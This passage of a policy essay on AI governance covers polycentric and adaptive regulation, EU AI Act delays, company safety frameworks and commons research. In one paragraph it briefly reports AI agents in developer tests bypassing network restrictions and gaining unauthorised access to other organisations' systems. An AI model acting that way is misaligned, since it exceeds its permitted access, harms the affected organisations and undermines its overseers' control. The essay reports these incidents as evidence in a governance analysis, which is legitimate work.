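| Number of authorities | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a common cause half the time | At least one fails, if independent |
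|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.05% | 27% |
| 10 | Practically zero | 5% | 65% |

Smaller authorities may make fewer mistakes because they know their own waters. But to do as well as the single agency against the parasite, each of the three would need a failure rate of about 3.5%, which is a lot to expect from local knowledge.

### Which AI harms stay where they start

Ostrom stated both conditions, writing of "genuinely independent" authorities and "relatively separable" fisheries. Whether several centres make AI safer therefore depends on the harm.

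Many harms stay within the place whose rules allowed them. If one country's rule on hiring software fails to prevent discrimination, job applicants there suffer and other countries can learn from the mistake. Ostrom's calculation fits such cases fairly well, though less well if employers everywhere use software that runs on the same few models. Regulators can share errors too. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises an expert dialogue in which some participants thought that the standards for the EU's AI Act might become a de facto global benchmark. That would save companies money, but it would also spread any mistake in the standards.

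A dangerous model's weights are closer to the parasite. Anyone who obtains them can copy them, so one company's poor security or one country's lax rules can expose people everywhere. A single failure can also expose people everywhere if an AI system escapes its developer's control or helps somebody make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

A failure at one organisation can spread to another. Between May and July 2026, as *Who Can Say No?* recounts, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a separate company. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The rival developers had made similar mistakes, but one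 also checked its own tests after the other's disclosure, which is the kind of learning one would hope for from several centres of decision.

The effects of rules can also cross borders. In June, a single government department made Fable 5 unavailable worldwide, and no other country could have prevented this with better rules of its own.

Several centres can still help against a global danger when only one of them has to succeed. Suppose three institutes test the same model, each has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, and any of them can raise the alarm. All three will miss the flaw one time in a thousand if their methods are independent, but one time in ten if they all run the same tests, which is no better than having a single institute.

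A warning is only useful if somebody acts on it. According to *Who Can Say No?*, independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything, governments can regulate only within their borders, and no structure connects the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. Centres with different powers cannot replace one another, so when prevention depends on several of them, all of them have to act. If preventing a disaster requires an evaluator to notice the flaw, a company to admit it and a government to order a halt, and each independently does its part 90% of the time, prevention fails about 27% of the time.

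Roughly in line with this arithmetic, *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that overlapping authorities create resilience through redundancy. But it calls for international coordination on existential risks and basic rights, and would leave societies free to experiment with much of the rest.

### How large a group can become before its leader exploits it

In Ostrom's coastal example, the authorities make honest mistakes. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) gives a separate reason for having several centres: the leader of a large group has less to fear from losing a member.

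In their model, agents either act alone or join a group under a leader, called its centre. Running a group costs a fixed amount κ per round, and its *m* members, including the centre, share this equally. Each ordinary member also loses ℓ per round by giving up control of its own decisions. Joining pays if the saving at least covers that loss:

κ − κ/*m* ≥ ℓ, or *m* ≥ κ/(κ − ℓ)

With κ = 12 and ℓ = 6, the smallest worthwhile group has two members. Each member's share of κ is then 6 instead of 12, which just makes up for the lost control.

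The upper limit comes from the centre's temptation to exploit a member, which gains it *d* per round at that member's expense. Members commit themselves for *L* rounds. When the commitment ends, an exploited member notices and leaves with probability α, and from then on the centre pays a larger share of the fixed cost. The extra cost to the centre is κ/(*m* − 1) − κ/*m*, which equals κ/(*m*(*m* − 1)) and shrinks quickly as the group grows. After each round the game continues with probability δ, so it outlasts the commitment with probability δ^*L*. The centre gains nothing by exploiting a member as long as

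*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ ακδ^*L* / (*d*(1 − δ^*L*))

If α = 0.5, δ^*L* = 0.8 and *d* = 1, the right-hand side is (0.5 × 12 × 0.8)/0.2 = 24. A group of five passes the test because 5 × 4 = 20 is below 24, but a group of six fails because 6 × 5 = 30 is above it. A centre that loses a member is worse off by 0.6 per round in a group of five, but by only 0.4 in a group of six. Groups that are both worthwhile and accountable therefore have two to five members, so 30 agents need at least six such groups and can form at most 15.

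Better information can reduce the number of centres needed. If members always noticed exploitation and left (α = 1), the right-hand side would double to 48 and groups of seven would be safe, so five centres would be enough for 30 agents. A longer commitment can require more centres. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also point out that audits, legal penalties or a collective walkout could deter the leader of a larger group from exploiting its members.

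The formulas give the group sizes that could be accountable, but do not predict whether agents will form such groups. To see what agents would do, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents controlled by OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna. These used different numbers, for which the accountable sizes are three to seven, and exploited members always left at the next opportunity. Half of the simulations began with everyone in one group and half with everyone alone. Each lasted 20 periods, and agents could change groups between periods.

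At least two groups of accountable size existed in 117 of the 200 periods, but they did not last. Groups kept growing, some to 14 members, until their centres exploited members and the groups broke up. After the first period, members were exploited 53% of the time in the simulations that began with a single group and 42% of the time in the others. The centres took nearly all the gains from sharing costs. In the simulations that began with one group, the centres took 104% of the gains, which left the other members slightly worse off than if they had stayed alone.

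Exit failed to discipline the centres partly because they could replace the members they lost. Members who had left could often rejoin later, under a rule that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues added to imitate the turnover in real organisations. They also put 1,988 of Luna's decisions to a more capable model, GPT-6 Sol, which chose to exploit additional members in 42% of cases, compared with 32% for Luna. Where only Sol did so, its explanations mostly mentioned that new or returning members would make up for those who left, while Luna's mentioned the lasting cost of losing them. (Such explanations may not be the real causes of a model's decisions.)

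Ten runs from five random seeds are not much evidence, and Sol never ran a society of its own. The study also did not test whether centres controlled by the same model tend to make the same decisions at the same time. If they do, six centres that all rely on one AI system would offer little more protection against error than one centre.

The model's main gap for AI policy is its assumption that groups can harm only their own members. If an AI company moves from a strict regulator to a lenient one, in the model it is a member escaping exploitation, and its move puts healthy pressure on the strict regulator. But in reality the strict rules may have been protecting the public.

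### Police departments and water systems

The classic evidence for polycentric governance comes from American policing. In the 1970s, reformers argued that large police departments would be more efficient than small ones. Elinor Ostrom and colleagues tested this in Indianapolis, Chicago and St Louis by comparing similar neighbourhoods served by small and large departments. They found no case in which a large centralised department did better than the smaller ones across several measures, and researchers in Grand Rapids and Nashville found the same. In a study of 80 metropolitan areas, departments rarely duplicated one another's work.

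Policing in metropolitan areas was more efficient when many departments did direct work such as patrols but only a few ran radio communications and crime laboratories. By analogy, many authorities might supervise how hospitals, schools and banks use AI, while a few well-equipped laboratories test the models.

Policing suits the theory better than frontier AI does. A badly run patrol in one suburb does little damage in the next, and dissatisfied residents can compare departments and vote or move. The departments were also not randomly assigned, so the matched neighbourhoods may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

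Later research on other kinds of governance is more mixed. *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, a 2023 review by Baldwin and colleagues, found both good and bad outcomes. *Breaking bad* compares the water systems of New York City and Flint, Michigan, which began with the same basic structure, in which local, state and federal authorities share responsibility. New York's system has been an international model for decades, while in Flint a series of errors in the mid-2010s left lead in the drinking water. The number of authorities therefore cannot explain the difference. Overlapping authorities protect people only if one acts when another fails, which may not happen if each assumes that another will act.

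Michael McGinnis, Elizabeth Baldwin and Andreas Thiel argued in 2020 that polycentric systems have built-in tendencies towards dysfunction, including coordination failures, inequality between participants and a bias towards small changes. This bias is useful when large changes are risky, but a serious handicap if a new AI model requires a quick response.

Tiffany Morrison and colleagues argued in 2019 that research on polycentric governance had neglected power. Some participants write the rules, some have discretion over how to apply them, and some influence what everyone else regards as the problem. Two centres can therefore be formally independent while one largely decides what the other does. This weakens the redundancy argument, because it is another way that several centres can fail together. If five regulators all depend on a company for information about its model, one misleading report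 can mislead all five.

### Should one organisation govern AI?

Cihon and colleagues used the history of international treaties to weigh up a central organisation for AI. One advantage would be the power to settle conflicts between rules. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged countries to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with HFCs. HFCs are potent greenhouse gases, so this conflicted with climate policy, and governments took decades to resolve the conflict. In trade, by contrast, the World Trade Organization is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaching its rules. A central organisation would also be cheaper to take part in, which matters most to poor countries and campaign groups that cannot send people to dozens of meetings.

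The main drawback of a central organisation is that it is slow. Nineteen countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs in 1947, while 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut in the round of talks that began in 1986. A central organisation also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement on climate change so that the United States could join without a vote in the Senate, but the United States later left.

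Cihon and colleagues add that a central institution concentrates the risk of failure, whereas a decentralised arrangement would fail in the same way only if all its parts failed at once. This is Ostrom's calculation without the numbers, and it depends on the same conditions. It is a good argument about the survival of institutions but a weaker one about safety, because ten regulators can all survive while a thief steals a model from the one company whose regulator failed to supervise it.

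Whether polycentric governance is better at resisting lobbying is also disputed. *From Firms to Computation* argues that governance is harder to capture when several bodies can each block a decision. Cihon and colleagues agree that a single organisation gives lobbyists a convenient target, but note that only powerful interests can afford to send representatives to every forum. Having many forums also lets governments take an issue to whichever suits them. This can break a deadlock, as when campaigners took the issue of landmines to a new forum and obtained a ban, but it also lets governments move a difficult issue to a forum with no power.

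They conclude that a well-designed central body could help, but a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation because it would be hard to replace. For now, they recommend checking whether existing bodies contradict one another, coordinate, and fill gaps in the rules.

Later authors have mostly preferred to improve the existing network. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) see strengthening the current weak set of institutions as the most desirable and realistic path. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) suggests that a network may suit AI better than a single point of control. Part of the reasoning is that rival powers would not agree to a strong central organisation. This forecast about adoption is probably sound, but it leaves open whether such an organisation would work better if it existed.

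*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends starting with bilateral agreements, groups of laboratories and pilot projects instead of waiting for a global treaty. It acknowledges the common objection that such efforts are irrelevant without broader participation. The parasite example helps show when this is true. Suppose three countries have rules that each fail 10% of the time, and one failure harms everyone. If two of them adopt a single joint rule with the same failure rate, the risk of harm falls from 27% to 19%. But if the third country is certain to fail, the harm occurs whatever the other two do. A partial agreement is therefore worth having if the outsiders are reasonably careful or cannot yet build the dangerous system.

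### The arrangement in 2026

AI governance has many centres. A draft report that Tanner and colleagues discuss sorts policy instruments into layers by how abstract they are, and counts 15 layers in 2025, up from eight in 2020. Governments have held summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. At Seoul in 2024 they committed to a network of AI safety institutes in ten countries and the European Union, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the Global Dialogue on AI governance that the United Nations held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

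Far fewer countries take part than this suggests. In 2024 the United Nations estimated that only the G7 members belonged to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred countries belonged to none (Chesterman 2026, *Architecture Without an Architect?*). Most of the agreements are not binding. Chatham House judges that no international institution has made substantial progress on global AI governance and that most lack the means to enforce rules against powerful states and companies.

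The centres take account of one another only in places. The Hiroshima AI Process's reporting framework, for example, connects with the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act. Participants in the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarise wanted more such links, including published comparisons to show companies that complying with one framework largely satisfies others. Some said reconciling overlapping requirements takes effort that could go into better practices, especially in small organisations. But they also saw a danger that harmonised rules would sink to the lowest common denominator.

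Other links are still being planned. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026) reports that a European conference in May 2026 proposed non-voting liaisons between the UN's independent panel on AI and the advisory group of the Internet Governance Forum, so that the two bodies could exchange information. For now, this part of the arrangement is closer to fragmentation than to a polycentric system under the 1961 definition.

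Chesterman's main objection is that talk of what "we" should do about AI hides the fact that a few companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Governments still control markets, infrastructure and important supplies, but neither they nor the companies have much incentive to use their power for a common purpose. A country without a frontier developer can experiment with rules on how its hospitals use AI, and Ostrom's argument applies there, but its rules will have much less influence on how Anthropic or DeepSeek trains a model.

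For harms that cross borders, then, the centres that matter most are probably a handful of companies and the governments of the United States and China. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that China wants to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance. Two separate systems would allow more independent experiments with rules for AI in schools and hospitals. But a dangerous model could escape from either system, and each side might learn too late about a failure on the other.

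## Adaptive governance: learning from results and changing the rules

Authorities can learn from one another's failures only if someone records each rule's effects and someone can change the rule afterwards. Under adaptive governance, authorities plan to monitor the results of their rules and revise them accordingly. This requires less accurate forecasts than ordinary rule-making, since the first version of a rule only has to be a tolerable starting point. But it relies on a different prediction, that the results will appear in time and that authorities will act on them.

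### From fisheries to governance

The idea comes from adaptive management, which the ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed in the 1970s. Rist's *Adaptive management* attributes its development partly to frustration with attempts to use models to make predictions. Holling and Walters proposed treating each policy for a river or fishery as a way to learn how that river or fishery works.

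Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, describes two steps in adaptive management. Scientists, managers and others first build a model together, which they use to discard hopeless options and identify gaps in knowledge. They then design a large field experiment to fill the most important gaps.

A manager can also learn passively, by adopting the policy that looks best, monitoring the results and adjusting the policy in response. This is cheaper, but it can leave the most important question unanswered. Fishing had greatly reduced the sockeye salmon in the Fraser River in British Columbia, and Walters and a colleague suspected that the stocks would recover to a much more productive level if the fleet caught less. A manager who kept the catch steady would never find out whether they were right, because the records would contain no years with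 large stocks.

Government biologists proposed a cheaper trial at one or a few spawning sites. Walters and his colleague replied that a small trial would miss the main effect, that a growing population might recolonise sites it had abandoned. Pink salmon had already done this in the same river. A landslide nearly eliminated them from its upper part early in the twentieth century. A few thousand reappeared in one tributary in the early 1950s, and several million were returning by the late 1980s. Small trials of AI rules have the same weakness. A test with ten companies can show what compliance costs, but not whether a whole market would move to open models.

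Legislators can also write a review date into law, but that doesn't determine how officials will learn anything before then. The negotiators of a 1994 US regulation on the by-products of disinfecting drinking water planned both the review and the learning. They agreed on an interim rule, what new data to collect, and that the rule would be reconsidered in light of those data.

That example comes from Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, which extended the idea from management to governance. The change of word matters because a manager is in charge, whereas people who share a resource differ in their values, interests and power, and nobody fully controls them. Dietz and colleagues set five requirements:

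1. *Provide information.* It must be trustworthy and match the scale of the decision. Canada set generous catch limits for northern cod using figures that treated several populations as one stock. Inshore fishers, who were catching ever smaller fish, doubted the figures, but officials ignored them and the fishery collapsed.
2. *Deal with conflict.* On the Mississippi, engineers, landowners, environmental groups and academics built a model of the river together, tested it against past data and then agreed on how to manage the water.
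3. *Induce compliance.* Penalties generally work best when they start small and grow with repeated offences, and when users regard those who impose them as legitimate.
4. *Provide infrastructure.* Private grazing land was expensive to enforce until barbed wire made it cheap.
5. *Be prepared for change.* Some of what people now believe is wrong, and the system will change anyway, so fixed rules are likely to fail.

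AI policy probably neglects infrastructure more than any other requirement. The June order shut out every user because Anthropic lacked the infrastructure to quickly tell foreign users from American ones.

### The loop and its four conditions

In adaptive governance, officials repeatedly act, observe what happens, infer what the rule contributed, decide what to change, and revise the rule. Each step can fail, and the possible failures imply four conditions for the process to work.

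Officials can learn from a policy's effects only if they can see them and have something to compare them with. Anthropic, for example, can count the attacks that its new filter blocks, but not the successful attacks that nobody notices.

Officials draw conclusions about the system as it was when it produced their data. If the system has changed by the time they revise the rule, they will be correcting a mistake that no longer matters, so feedback has to arrive faster than the system changes.

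People live under the first version of a rule until its results have been studied and the rule revised. Adaptive governance therefore works only if the harm from a mistaken rule is reversible, or at least small enough to bear. A filter that blocks too many harmless requests meets this condition, but a rule that leaves a dangerous model's weights open to theft does not.

Finally, deciding and revising require someone who has the authority to change the rule and a reason to use that authority. An evaluator who can only publish a report completes three of the loop's five steps.

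Dietz and colleagues drew two of these conditions from field evidence. They found that shared resources are easier to govern when monitoring is cheap and when technology, users and economic conditions change at a moderate rate. They also noted that few settings meet all the conditions that make governance easy.

### A three-year review of six-month models

If a law requires regulators to review a rule every three years, and companies replace their leading models every six months, there will be six generations of models between reviews. Fixed numbers in the rule, such as a compute threshold, will also become outdated. If the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, they will be about 91 times as large by the first review.

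Collecting evidence and agreeing on a revision also take time. Let *T* be the time between reviews, *L* the time from collecting the evidence to putting the revised rule into force, and *τ* the time between generations of models. The evidence is *L*/*τ* generations old when the revised rule starts and (*L* + *T*)/*τ* generations old when the next revision replaces it. On average its age is

(*L* + *T*/2) / *τ*

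With *T* = 3 years, *L* = 1 year and *τ* = 0.5 years, the rule starts two generations behind and ends eight behind.

| Time between reviews | Time from evidence to revised rule | Average age of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 year | 5 generations |
| 3 years | 3 months | 3.5 generations |
| 1 year | 1 year | 3 generations |
| 1 year | 3 months | 1.5 generations |

Annual reviews are less useful if each revision still takes a year. The delay also matters more for some rules than for others. A duty to report serious incidents hardly needs updating, while a list of specific tests for dangerous abilities may be useless after two generations of models.

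The more often officials review a rule, the less evidence they have for each review. Suppose there are 12 serious incidents a year without the rule and 8 with it. If officials compare *t* years before the rule with *t* years after it, they should expect a difference of 4*t* incidents, with a standard deviation of about √(20*t*) from chance if incidents are independent. The difference reaches two standard deviations, a common threshold for taking it seriously, only after five years, when companies will have replaced their models ten times.

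Counting near misses can ease this conflict. If they are ten times as common as incidents and the rule reduces them by the same third, six months of data before the rule and six months after are enough to detect the effect. The comparison would still mix the rule's effect with the effects of anything else that changed at the same time, including the models. But the shorter wait is a good reason to make companies report near misses as well as incidents.

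### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that regulators tend to get either the knowledge or the power they need, but seldom both at once:

1. To control a technology well, people need to know its harmful effects and be able to change how others use it.
2. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects.
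3. By the time its effects are visible, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.
4. Therefore control is easy when people know too little and hard when they know enough.

The AI Act is a good example of how little legislators may know when they first draft a rule. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its original risk categories did not cover general-purpose models. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) points out that legislators could add a category for these models only because they were still negotiating the Act.

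The premise about late control holds for some AI models but not others. A model that runs only on its developer's servers remains technically easy to control after release, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed. But nobody can withdraw an open model that thousands of people have downloaded, so it becomes hard to control on the day it is released, long before anyone depends on it and possibly before anyone has seen what it can do.

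Closed models can still become hard to withdraw for the economic reasons Collingridge gave. The June order took Mythos 5 away from American defenders when they had only just started using it. A similar order after five years of reliance would do much more damage, and officials would be more reluctant to issue it.

Staged release eases the dilemma because it produces some knowledge while control is still easy. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, which gives it a chance to observe real use while it can still stop. This works for dangers that a few hundred careful users would reveal, but it works badly for the kind of effect that Walters feared the small salmon trial would miss.

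Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct, which is a reason for keeping a model's weights closed until there is decent evidence about its effects.

### How often institutions have managed to learn

Walters acknowledges that his own method, adaptive management, is rarely used. Over 20 years he helped plan 25 adaptive management projects for rivers and coasts. Seven led to large experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication. In two others, the planners could find no practical experiment. The rest were either dropped or never moved past improving their models.

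Walters blames institutions for this. Agencies kept paying for more detailed models in the hope of avoiding an experiment. They considered experiments too expensive or too risky, often without asking whether the existing policy was safer. Researchers and officials protected their own programmes. Environmentalists also disagreed among themselves, for example when restoring an ecosystem would threaten an endangered species that had prospered under the old management.

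Ten years later, there had been more attempts, but the results were no better. Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, counts more than 100 attempts, most of which never led to an experiment, and reports serious monitoring problems in the handful that did. This time he attributes the failures to a lack of money for monitoring, decision-makers who would not admit uncertainty, and too few people willing to do the hard work.

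*Adaptive management of biological systems* (Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer) reports similar results from a wider search. It found 1,336 articles on adaptive management, of which 61 claimed to put it into practice. Those 61 described 54 projects, only 13 of which had published monitoring data. *Appraising Adaptive Management* (Lee, 1999) had already concluded that adaptive management was more influential as an idea than as a practical way of learning about ecosystems.

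Requiring an adaptive approach by law does not guarantee it either. California's Marine Life Protection Act required one for evaluating protected areas. Walters, in a comment in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, says that many groups helped choose the sites but few took much interest in the monitoring needed to learn whether the sites did any good.

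The evidence closest to AI law comes from American regulation of health, safety and the environment. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for programmes that had committed in advance to reviewing a rule and also made a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the review. They collected 32 initiatives by searching earlier reports and asking lawyers and officials for examples. The five that qualified were the programmes for air pollutants, aircraft safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition. They were looking for promising cases, so the share among all US rules must be far below five in 32.

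McCray and colleagues excluded over half of the 32 because they could not confirm that these had been carried out or had changed the substance of a rule. Six of those excluded were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other agencies changed rules without gathering evidence about their effects. The highway safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used them to adjust a rule.

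The air pollution programme shows how regular reviews and research can improve rules. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its standards every five years and paid for a ten-year research programme on airborne particles. The agency first regulated visible smoke, then particles under 10 micrometres, and later those under 2.5, as research showed that smaller particles did more harm. It often missed the five-year deadline, and began several reviews only after opponents sued.

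All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rules. For instance, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on some DC-10s and critics alleged that officials had resisted the board's advice. By one count, the authorities have carried out over 80% of its more than 10,000 recommendations.

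Pressure to review rules generally came from outside the agencies. McCray and colleagues found no agency that had enthusiastically promoted correcting its own rules. Some of the reasons for this reluctance are reasonable. Enforcing a rule that may soon disappear seems unfair, changing course can look weak, and budgets barely cover new rules. The companies and campaigners who fight over new rules rarely demand reviews of old ones, perhaps because companies value stability and campaigners expect to be outspent each time a rule is reopened.

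A frontier AI regulator has only a handful of companies to watch, which is an advantage over fisheries. But feedback is slower relative to the pace of change, and many of the reasons for failure in fisheries were not specific to fishing. Given this record, a clause saying that an AI rule "will be reviewed" is weak evidence that anyone will review it, let alone learn from the result.

### What adaptive rules for AI would measure

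Reuel and Undheim proposed in 2024 that governments set up permanent AI committees, staffed by officials and advised by outside experts. The committees would monitor technical progress and a compulsory register of AI incidents. They would lead scheduled revisions of the rules, or recommend new requirements for governments to adopt through a shortened procedure. Governments could start with a few pilot programmes.

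The proposal specifies who would monitor and who would propose changes, but not how many incidents, or what kind, would justify a change. It also puts the committees inside government, whereas an earlier proposal had placed them outside. That probably gives them more influence over the rules, but somewhat weakens the separation between assessing and deciding that all five American programmes share. Reuel and Undheim acknowledge the risks of industry capture, shallow analysis, weak oversight and uncertainty for business. Their remedies include independent reviews, published timetables and a period in which the old and new rules are both valid.

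Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that ministries, courts and regulators track how long AI systems can work on their own, which tools they can use and how reliable they are in each field. They would also record incidents, near misses and model updates. Senior officials would agree in advance which findings automatically trigger tighter access, independent review, more human oversight or suspension. The whole arrangement would be reviewed every three or six months.

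By the formula above, a quarterly review whose results took effect within another three months would keep the evidence less than one generation old on average. A parliament could not keep to this schedule, but a ministry might for its own use of AI, Xavier's main subject, because it can change its internal rules without a new law. Nobody has tested the framework, as Xavier says. A ministry that suspends its own use of a model also does not stop the developer from training the next one.

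Neither proposal includes a deliberate experiment of the kind Walters wanted, though one would be fairly easy to design for some rules. For example, a regulator could randomly choose which of 40 hospitals must have an outside audit of their diagnostic software this year and which next year, then compare the two groups' errors. The regulator would learn very little from the same design with five frontier companies.

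### When revision looks like retreat

The main objection to adaptive governance is that the power to revise a rule can be used to abandon it. Lobbyists who lose the first vote can try again at each review, and officials can justify a concession by saying they learned from the rule's results.

Expecting a rule to be postponed can also cause the postponement. Suppose a company must spend €6 million now to be ready for a new rule, and being unready would cost it €10 million if the rule applied on time. If the company thinks the chance of postponement is *q*, preparing is worthwhile only when (1 − *q*) × 10 > 6, so *q* must be below 40%. Each postponement makes the next seem more likely, so fewer companies prepare. Regulators then have a sensible reason to postpone again, because the industry isn't ready. Companies that prepared on time lose money compared with those that waited.

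The European Union has just given companies reason to make this calculation. The AI Act's duties for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores credit, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before that date and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028.

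There is a good case that this was learning. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* quotes the lawyer Joerg Heidrich, who thought the original date practically impossible to meet. The official text published by the Council of the European Union also cites experience with the parts of the Act already in force. Legislators kept the duties for general-purpose models, and the Commission gained its power to fine those models' developers on 2 August 2026 as planned. Legislators also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

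The case for erosion starts with the pressure. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* mentions reports of lobbying by American and European technology companies and of concerns raised by Washington, alongside Commissioner Henna Virkkunen's assurance that the delay "is not about backing down from the rules". Some duties also became lighter. Employers once had to *ensure* that staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to support this. (The Commission had wanted to remove the duty altogether.)

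Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists two changes that matter more for learning than the delay itself. Companies no longer have to use a common template for their plans to monitor systems after sale, which may make the results harder to compare. Member states also now have until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out AI under supervision. If legislators wanted to learn from the extra sixteen months, they should have sped up the sandboxes instead.

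The delay is also harder to reverse than it looks. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system that goes on sale before the new date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though a separate rule covers systems for public authorities. Some hiring software launched in 2027 may therefore be exempt from the duties for years.

Legislators learned that the machinery was not ready. They could not have learned whether the high-risk duties protect job applicants, because those duties had never applied. In the terms used by McCray and colleagues, this is close to changing without learning. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) makes a similar complaint from the opposite political side. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU gained time without fixing the problem.

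Companies can even more easily revise their safety frameworks, the published policies in which they say which dangerous abilities they will test for and what safeguards each would require. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as it publicly discloses the change. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 it released a new version that dropped this unilateral promise and put more weight on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

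Anthropic justifies the change by saying it has learned that tests of dangerous abilities give less clear answers than it had hoped, and that if one careful company paused, less careful ones would set the pace. Critics could answer that a promise to pause is only worth having when rivals are close behind, and that Anthropic gave it up at just that point. The company's latest changes, the pretraining delay and the 14-day waiting period of November 2026, tighten its rules. They are evidence against a steady retreat, although both are much smaller steps than an open-ended pause. Xavier notes that there is still little evidence about how well such frameworks work, so an outsider cannot say whether the February version made Anthropic's models more dangerous.

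The reasons a regulator or company gives for revising a rule are weak evidence that it has learned something, because it would give much the same reasons if it were retreating under pressure. Standards were late, for example, whether the revision was a lesson or a retreat. It would be more informative to know whether the evidence for the change existed before the pressure for it, and whether someone with no stake in the answer had assessed that evidence. A company could make this easy to check by stating beforehand which test results would justify loosening a safeguard, and publishing the results when it loosens one.

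The direction of changes over time also helps show whether evidence is driving them. The Environmental Protection Agency's reviews tightened some air standards and relaxed others, as one would expect if it was. If a company's revisions were equally likely to go either way, the chance that five in a row would all loosen its framework would be about 3%. A company can still be revising honestly in one direction if its first version erred in one direction, as most official estimates of regulatory costs did, but it should then be able to show the error.

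The AI Act will provide a clearer test. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission originally proposed to link the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, but legislators replaced this with fixed dates. If the standards and authorities are ready by December 2027 and the duties apply, the official explanation will look right. If everything is ready but legislators postpone the duties again, it will look like erosion. If the standards are late again, telling the two apart will require finding out who delayed them.

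## What research on shared resources can predict

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will produce no results before December 2027. Researchers who study fisheries, forests and irrigation canals can already compare hundreds of finished cases and see which communities ran out of fish or water, so they should be among the people best able to predict the effects of rules.

### Hardin's tragedy and Ostrom's answer

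Fisheries, forests and irrigation canals are common-pool resources, which are hard to fence off and which one user's consumption reduces for others. Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, her Nobel lecture, distinguishes four kinds of goods:

| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves about as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to keep people out** | Common-pool resources: fisheries, forests | Public goods: national defence, weather forecasts |
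| **Easy to keep people out** | Private goods: food, cars | Toll goods: theatres, private clubs |

In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share such a resource will ruin it, which he called the tragedy of the commons:

1. Each user gets the whole benefit of taking more and bears only a share of the damage.
2. Anyone who holds back alone mostly leaves more for the others to take.
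3. The users cannot change this situation themselves.
4. Therefore they will overuse the resource unless the state takes control or somebody owns it privately.

Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and an extra cow earns its owner €100 but does €300 of damage to the grazing. The owner bears a tenth of the damage and gains €70, while the group loses €200. If all ten add a cow, each gains €100 and loses €300. With *n* users, an extra cow that earns *b* and does damage *d* benefits its owner and harms the group whenever

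*b* < *d* < *nb*

The range widens as the group grows.

Ostrom rejected the premise that users cannot change their situation. In laboratory experiments, people divided their tokens between a shared resource and an activity with a fixed wage, without talking to one another. Ostrom reports that they earned 37% of the possible maximum when each had 10 tokens, and −3% when each had 25. Hardin's theory predicts these results well. But when the experimenters let people talk, they overused the resource less, although nothing forced them to keep their agreements.

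Field evidence also contradicts the premise. In the 1950s and 1960s many developing countries nationalised their land and water. Local rules lost their legal force, governments could not pay for enough monitoring, and resources that villages had controlled became open to anyone. In a study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal, farmers with crude dams of mud, rock and timber grew more than farmers on modern concrete systems run by national agencies. Hardin's theory is therefore a poor forecast for neighbours who can communicate, though it is a decent one for strangers who cannot.

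### No single rule that works

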